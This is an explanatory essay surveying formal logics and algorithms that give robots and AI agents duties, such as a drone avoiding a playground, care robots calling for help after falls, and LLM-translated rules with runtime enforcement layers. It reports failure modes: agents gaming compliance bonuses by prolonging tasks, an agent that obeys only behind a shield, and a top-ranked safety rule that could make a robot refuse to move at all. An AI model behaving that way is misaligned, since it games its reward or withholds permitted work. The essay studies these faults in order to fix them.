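In their 2024 follow-up, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an obligation operator for whole policies, ⊗[α s-stit: A], which holds if every optimal policy guarantees A. If the best policy is to walk to the bed and reconnect the ventilator, the robot already has a duty to reconnect it while still at the door.

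### The drone and the playground

Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The shortest route passes a children's playground, where an accident would be especially bad. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want the drone to have this duty:

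⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75[¬◇playground]]

Here ◇ means "eventually", so the drone ought to see to it that it has at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground. The obligation uses a probability because the drone cannot guarantee that it will avoid the playground in the wind, and its best possible chance of doing so is 99.8%.

Their first algorithm checks whether an agent has a given duty:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected reward.
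2. Delete every action that this policy doesn't use.
3. Use an existing probabilistic model checker, Storm, to test whether the formula inside the ought holds in what remains. If it does, the agent has the duty.

Under the drone's highest-reward policy, the chance of avoiding the playground is close to zero, so the drone does not have the duty.

The algorithm can handle fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried 20 formulas on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. The seven checks with reported times took 21 to 25 seconds each. However, if several policies are optimal, the algorithm picks one and checks only that one. It can therefore report a duty that the agent doesn't have, an error their earlier algorithm for driving software couldn't make. They note that checking every optimal policy would fix this.

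They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. When a checkpoint carries a high reward, the drone ought to have at least a 70% chance of reaching it on the next move. If the wind blows the drone north instead, it ought to have at least a 60% chance of getting back to the start, where it can try again.

### Changing the policy

The second algorithm changes a policy so that it satisfies the formula, and leaves the reward alone. The policy gives each action in each state a probability, which makes 64 adjustable numbers for the drone. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each number would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, then adjusts the numbers in the direction that helps most. It can do the same for the expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of balancing the two:

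| Method | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | near 0 | 142 |
| **Mix the safest policy with the original one** | near 1 | about 110 |
| **Always follow the average of the two directions** | near 1 | just under 110 |
| **Improve safety when below 75%, and reward otherwise** | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

They favour the last method because it earns almost 10% more than the others while still meeting the threshold. But with that method the drone flies over the playground on a quarter of its trips, whereas with the others it almost never does. This means that once the threshold is met, any extra safety can be traded for reward.

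They also tested the last method on 24 random grids where the agent had to discover the rewards. It could collect coins worth 5 points each, but it had a duty to avoid them with a probability above 0.75. During training, a filter called a shield blocked any action that would violate the duty. The agent's probability of avoiding coins rose but levelled off, on average, a little below 0.75.

A second group of agents trained behind the shield but followed only the reward. Without the shield, their chance of avoiding coins would have been below 20% on average. An agent that is prevented from doing something wrong doesn't necessarily learn to avoid it, so a hospital couldn't safely remove such a shield after training.

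### Improving one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with a policy that satisfies the duty and improve it state by state. In each state, their algorithm picks the highest-value action among those that keep the chance of success above the threshold. They give a proof that the algorithm ends with a policy that still satisfies the duty and cannot be improved by changing any single action.

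The proof seems to have a gap, because the algorithm tests each state separately. Suppose a robot at the door must have at least an 80% chance of saving a patient. It has an 80% chance of reaching the bed in time. Once there, it can reconnect the ventilator carefully, which always works, or quickly, which works 80% of the time and earns more reward. With the careful method, the chance from the door is 80%, as required. But when the algorithm tests the state at the bed, the quick method also passes the 80% test, so the algorithm switches to the quick method. The chance of saving the patient from the door is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

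The experiments used very small models. In one with four states, the algorithm found the best policy. In one with six states, it got stuck on a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices can help it escape. On another task in the same model, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with its most successful setting.

### Penalties instead of bonuses

A designer can also change the agent's reward. De Giacomo and colleagues did this in 2019 with the "restraining bolt", which gives the agent a bonus whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic.

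Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that bonuses for compliance can backfire when a duty is conditional. An agent satisfies "if the ventilator is off, reconnect it" at every moment the ventilator is on. It therefore earns the bonus for doing nothing, and can earn more by prolonging its task.

In one example, a merchant in a simple game earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers to a market. A rule forbids it to take wood from trees. It can obey and deliver only ore, disobey and deliver both, or stay in an area full of bandits, collecting bonuses until the game stops it after 15 failed escapes. With γ = 0.9, no bonus makes obeying the best option, because obeying beats disobeying only if the bonus is above 103.1 and beats staying with the bandits only if the bonus is below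 60.0.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead. For a duty to do α when β holds, the agent pays a penalty when β is true and α is false, and an uneventful moment earns nothing. The program tracks each rule separately and resets after a violation, so a second violation costs as much as the first. They tested this on a larger map with three sets of rules:

- **Pacifist.** The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. It had to cross one such area, where it handed over its goods, and then went around a second one.
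- **Environmentally friendly.** The merchant loses 100 points for taking wood, but gets them back if it wasn't already carrying any. It took wood exactly once.
- **Early.** The merchant loses 50 points if it doesn't reach the market by sunset. It took a shorter, less profitable route.

The pacifist merchant handled a contrary-to-duty obligation correctly. It fulfilled the secondary duty when it couldn't avoid violating the primary one, and went back to obeying the primary one as soon as it could. But Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties for violations by trial and error, and the merchant would still break a rule if the goods were worth more than the penalty.

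### Ranking the rules

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each rule as a separate goal and rank the rules. An algorithm then calculates penalties large enough for the agent to put higher-ranked rules first. Designers can switch individual rules on or off after training.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by the researchers, describes a test in which the merchant had a duty to avoid dangerous areas and a higher-ranked duty to reach the market by a deadline. The merchant entered a dangerous area once, because it couldn't otherwise have left the start of the map. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although crossing it would have brought more resources.

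Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the rules never conflict, a policy that is optimal for every rule minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each one. Discounting makes later violations count for less, which is harmless for a merchant but not when each violation is a death. With γ = 0.9, a death seven steps from now counts for about 0.48 of a death now, so the agent would let two people die in seven steps' time rather than let one die immediately.

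Strict ranking causes another problem when some risk is unavoidable. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended the method to neural networks and the game Pac-Man. They point out that if everything an agent does carries some risk of violating the top rule, it may ignore its task and all the other rules to reduce that risk very slightly. A robot nurse whose top rule was never to injure anyone might refuse to move, since any movement could knock somebody over. Neufeld and colleagues let a large improvement on a lower-ranked rule outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. This would allow the robot to move, but somebody would have to decide how much extra risk of death counts as marginal.

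### When the reward is wrong

The restraining bolts start from rules that people have written, whereas Expected Act Utilitarian logic derives an agent's duties from its reward, so a badly chosen reward produces bad duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot has a duty to help patients, then finds that it also has a duty to sometimes speed away afterwards. Presumably nobody thinks the robot *morally* ought to speed, but the logic gives it that duty because the reward happens to favour speeding.

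They reply in the 2022 paper that this is a reason to use the logic. As with the driving software, a statement such as "the robot ought to speed" reveals value judgements that are hard to see in a list of numbers. They also say that their logic doesn't commit anyone to a particular ethical theory, despite its name.

I think this is a good defence if we read the logic's "ought" as a description of what the reward encourages. But a designer still has to find the bad duties, and even short formulas can produce more than 100,000 true statements about what an agent ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a tool that learns from a designer's ratings which of these statements are interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students rated the tool's suggestions 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for random true statements. The test used a small grid with no ethical content, and the tool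 tended to keep suggesting statements about subjects that a student had already rated highly, so it might miss duties that nobody thought to look for.

The later papers instead keep the duty separate from the reward. The reward describes the drone's mission, people write down the duty to avoid the playground, and the algorithm searches for a good policy that satisfies it. This is safer, but the duty no longer comes from the drone's reward. If we ran the checking algorithm again after changing the drone's policy, it would still report no duty to avoid the playground, because it evaluates only the policy with the highest reward.

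Makarova and Abbas try to reconcile the two by supposing that the duty follows from a second, unstated reward. They admit that this looks circular, because defining the second reward requires saying which outcomes are best, and that may require a logical statement of the duty itself. They acknowledge that the second reward then seems unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea in stit logic that duties come from values. In practice, people have to supply the duty to protect life. The check is still useful because it can show that the reward they wrote doesn't support that duty.

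### How likely may a death be?

People also have to choose the probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the stakeholders will accept. Makarova and Abbas add that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's parts and a broader argument about what is acceptable.

The argument for a threshold is that no machine that moves among people is perfectly safe, so a duty that allowed no risk would be impossible to meet. Stating the threshold as a number also lets people debate it. One objection is that the people who accept the risk may not be the ones who bear it. For example, the hospital and the drone's operator might agree on 75% without consulting the children in the playground.

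A duty to give each patient a 99% chance of surviving the night is much weaker than a duty to ensure a 99% chance that nobody dies. If a robot gives each of 100 patients a 99% chance and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A 99% threshold doesn't require the robot to walk a little faster, even if that would raise a patient's chance from 99% to 99.9%, and the drone experiment suggests that an agent trained to maximise reward wouldn't do so. If the patient is so ill that her best chance is 60%, no policy can meet the threshold, so the duty lapses when she most needs help. A designer could add a duty to make her chance as high as possible in such cases. The method that switches between safety and reward already does something similar, since it keeps improving safety while the policy is below the threshold.

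The wrong threshold can require a reckless gamble. Suppose the mine rescuers have a duty to ensure at least a 50% chance that all ten miners survive. Blocking neither shaft violates this duty, because one miner is certain to die. Blocking one shaft at random satisfies it, although that kills five miners on average. If their duty is to make certain that at least nine survive, they have to block neither.

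## From rules in plain language to formal obligations

Hospitals and care homes write their duties in English, and every method described so far assumes that someone has already translated them into formulas. A rule for a home-care robot might read, "If the user falls, call for help within four minutes, unless the user has refused."

Let f range over falls and c over calls for help, with t(f) and t(c) for their times in minutes. One translation is:

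∀f [¬Refused(t(f)) → ∃c (t(f) ≤ t(c) ≤ t(f) + 4)]

In words, for every fall that happens while the user isn't refusing help, there is a call at the time of the fall or at most four minutes later. The formula describes which sequences of events comply with the duty, without using an operator for "ought". The robot meets the duty if the actual sequence is one of them.

The formula specifies several details that the English leaves open. It measures the deadline from the fall, so if the user falls in the bathroom and the robot finds him an hour later, the robot has already failed in a duty it couldn't have known about. If t(f) is instead the time when the robot detects the fall, a robot that takes an hour to find him and calls three minutes later has complied. A designer who uses the detection time therefore needs to add a separate duty to check on the user.

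An unconscious user hasn't refused, so under this formula the robot has to call. But if a designer took "has refused" to mean "hasn't agreed", the robot wouldn't have to call. The formula also tests for refusal only at the moment of the fall, so if the user waves the robot away at once and then passes out, the robot has no duty to call.

If four minutes pass without a call, the formula is false whatever happens next, so it doesn't require a call in the fifth minute, even though one might still save him.

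### The SLEEC language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present SLEEC, a language for writing such rules without logical notation, in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. The name comes from the initials of the five kinds of requirement in the title. The researchers developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred "when … then … unless" to the "if … then … else" that programmers use.

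Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the language for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. With the names simplified, their rule about falls is:

when UserOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes, unless not userAgrees then not CallHelp within 4 minutes

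Capitalized names are events, and lowercase names are measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time. The rule is triggered when the robot detects the user on the floor, so the time limit starts then. If the user doesn't agree, the duty to call becomes a ban on calling.

Getir Yaman and colleagues give each rule an exact meaning by translating it into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact over time. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The process for a rule repeats two stages:

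1. It waits for the trigger, and meanwhile lets the events in the response happen freely.
2. When the trigger occurs, it reads the measures at once, selects the response they call for, and allows only behaviour that fits that response. Then it returns to stage 1.

If a tock is a minute, CallHelp must occur within four tocks of UserOnFloor. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when it detected the user on the floor, and five tocks passed before it called for help.

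A rule can also state what must happen after a missed deadline, as in "CallHelp within 4 minutes otherwise SoundAlarm". *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions for the same language under which a robot that misses the call but then sounds the alarm has fulfilled the rule, much as a business that made amends for a late invoice counted as compliant.

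The two sets of definitions differ on how to treat a rule with no deadline. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definitions, "when UserOnFloor then CallHelp" allows any amount of time to pass before the call. Feng and colleagues treat a missing time limit as zero, so the robot has to call at once. A care home that moved its rules from one tool to the other could therefore change a duty even if the wording stayed the same.

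### When one "unless" follows another

The most worrying example is the fall rule for a robot that helps people dress. Getir Yaman and colleagues print it in this form, again with simpler names:

when UserFallen then HelpCalled within 1 minute, unless not userAgrees, unless emergency

An English speaker would probably take this to mean that in an emergency the robot calls whether or not the user agrees, and their explanation of the rule fits that reading. Under their formal definitions, however, the last "unless" whose condition is true decides the response, and an "unless" with no response of its own cancels the rule. So in an emergency, this rule doesn't require the robot to call anyone, even if the user asks it to.

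The checker confirmed that the robot's design satisfied this rule, although in that design the robot calls for help only if the user agrees. The result is correct for the rule as printed, but it does not show that the robot would call for somebody who is unconscious. Adding "then HelpCalled within 1 minute" after "emergency" would fix the rule.

Other researchers read a series of exceptions differently. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, it shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

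- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues explain that, to avoid needless interruptions, the robot checks for a physical problem only after encouraging the patient. Under the definitions of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the same clauses would bring a nurse at once. De Sanctis and colleagues do add that the robot's ordinary program, outside these rules, should deal with severe problems.

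### What the checks find

Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool checks two rules for conflict by running them side by side on the same events. It searches for a point at which the rules together allow nothing further to happen, except perhaps the passing of time. Calinescu and colleagues tested the home-care robot's fall rule against a rule that the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls and refuses help, the fall rule bans calls for four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off in the first two of those minutes, the ban covers the whole period for reporting the fire.

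Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but the robot may still have to wait up to a minute before it reports a fire. After that minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling about the fall against the user's wishes. An explicit exception for fires would be better, and Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot enforces its rules.

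Consent can also change during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's new consent settings forbid outdoor tracking. The system will break a requirement whether it continues or stops.

A rule is redundant if removing it would allow nothing new. Experts confirmed all the conflicts and redundancies that Getir Yaman and colleagues found in two case studies:

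| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | 17 | 21 |
| **Conflicts** | 8 | 3 |
| **Redundancies** | 22 | 6 |
| **Rules the design violated** | 1 of 2 checked | 1 of 5 checked |

The dressing robot's violation comes partly from how the formal language treats fallbacks. One rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt after the robot abandons dressing, and otherwise requires a call for help. Because the call is a fallback, the formal version of the rule forbids it during those two minutes. If the user has also just fallen, the robot can't complete the call within the one-minute deadline its designers set. A domain expert resolved this by relaxing the deadline. For a duty to protect life, it would be better to stop the dressing rule from blocking a call about a fall.

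Some faults appear only when a tool compares the rules with what people want from the system. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call for help within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore leaves within 25 minutes of the fall, although its designers wanted it to stay for at least 30. The same tool showed that the home-care robot could never call for an unresponsive user, who can't agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues now apply the ban on calling without the user's agreement only if the user is responsive, so the robot has to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer. A user confused after hitting his head could still answer and refuse the call.

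Feng and colleagues tested 233 rules from nine projects, after the people who wrote them had reviewed them by hand. The tool took less than a minute per project and reported 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases where the rules blocked something the system was meant to do, and 38 gaps, where the rules failed to prevent something undesirable. It also raised six concerns that people dismissed. More than half of the real faults were gaps, which the tool can find only if somebody has described the behaviour that the rules ought to prevent.

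### Language models as translators

Large language models can now do much of the work of writing formal rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) divides laws into short passages and has models translate them into a logic of obligations with exceptions. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses models to supply background facts that a checker needs, such as the link between collecting consent and then having it. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use models to explain conflicts between SLEEC rules in plain English.

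Models write formal rules fluently, but *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) notes that this fluency often comes with a loss of formal correctness. *Law And Order* (2026), on tax law, points out that a program can run without errors and still encode a rule that differs from the statute.

*AgentSpec* (2025) tested safety rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for agents acting in a physical environment. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. For a duty to protect life, the 29% they missed matter more than the few false alarms. The rules o1 wrote for self-driving cars prevented the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. Stronger models have since replaced o1 and may well miss fewer hazards.

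A translator also has to recognise which sentences state duties. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave models sentences with and without words such as "must", "ought to" and "should", and asked whether they were "deontic". For everyday sentences that don't describe obligations, GPT-4o answered yes to 2% without such a word and 98% with one. For sentences that do describe obligations, the figures were 6% and 99%.

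People also respond to these words, though much less strongly. On a scale of obligation from 0 to 5, their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

A model with this bias could turn "residents should bring an umbrella" into a duty. The opposite error, missing a duty, is more dangerous because a care manual may well state a duty without "must", as in "staff call an ambulance when a resident falls".

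Part of the effect may come from the question. "You must bring an umbrella" expresses an obligation, even if nobody is really obliged to bring one, so calling it deontic is reasonable. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, it answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must".

They also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, and asked the models whether the person still had to comply. The keywords made little difference to the answers, so the bias seems to affect how models label sentences more than how they reason about conflicts. The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. When given four worked examples and told to reason, the models labelled on average 28% of the everyday sentences with keywords as deontic, down from 88%, and still recognised 95% of the real obligations.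 All the models tested belong to the GPT-4o generation, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

An agent built from a language model chooses its next action by generating text, so nobody can show that it will follow a rule by reading its program line by line. Some systems put a separate program between the model and the world. In *AgentSpec*, each rule has a trigger, a condition to test and a measure to take if the condition holds. Testing the conditions adds only milliseconds to the agent's running time.

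*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order and timing of actions. It translates the rules into first-order logic and prevents the model from generating actions that would break them. In tests on several benchmarks, agents using the system followed the rules in 100% of cases, did no harm, and completed at least as many tasks as agents with earlier safeguards.

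De Sanctis and colleagues built a similar layer for their rehabilitation robot. It monitors events, works out which of nine rules apply and adjusts the robot's behaviour. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, and reported that it added negligible delay. People can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's main program.

A program can enforce a ban, such as "don't call if the user has refused", by blocking the agent's actions. It can't enforce "call within four minutes" this way, because the agent can break that rule by doing nothing. To enforce that duty, the program needs its own clock and, before time runs out, has to place the call itself or leave the agent no option but to call.

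Agent-C's perfect score measures how often agents obeyed the rules they had, while the 71% in *AgentSpec* measures the share of hazards the rules covered. An agent could obey every rule and still do nothing about three hazards in ten.

### Cheaper formulas, harder errors

Supporters of translation by models argue that it removes the main burden of formal methods. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that models can write its specifications from policies in plain language, which would let people with no training in logic obtain formal guarantees. This could save a lot of time. Feng and colleagues spent about 140 hours developing and evaluating their nine case studies, or about 36 minutes per rule, and a hospital may have thousands of rules. People also make mistakes, as the dressing robot's emergency clause shows, and a model could at least compare several translations of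 each sentence and flag any disagreement.

The objection is that this moves the error into the translation, where no proof can catch it. A prover checks only the formula, not whether it matches the English. If a model translates "unless the user has refused" as "unless the user hasn't agreed", the result can be consistent with every other rule and easy to enforce, but a robot that obeys it will not help unconscious people, because they cannot agree. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* makes the related complaint that current work treats verification mainly as a technical problem rather than a legal one.

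The objection is stronger, because people spent much of those 36 minutes deciding what the rules should be. SLEEC is so close to English that they can write a rule down quickly once they know what they want. Whether a confused user can refuse an ambulance is a question for doctors, lawyers and the user's family. If a model fills in an answer during translation without flagging it, it saves time by skipping their discussion.

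Models can still draft the formulas if people test the drafts on concrete cases, as Dennis and Fisher recommend for the house that wouldn't turn on its lights in a fire. For the fall rule, the cases would include an unconscious user, one who refuses and then passes out, and one who refuses just before the smoke alarm goes off. People should decide the right answers before they see the formula. If the model that translated the rule also writes the answers, it may misread the English the same way both times, and the test will pass despite the error.
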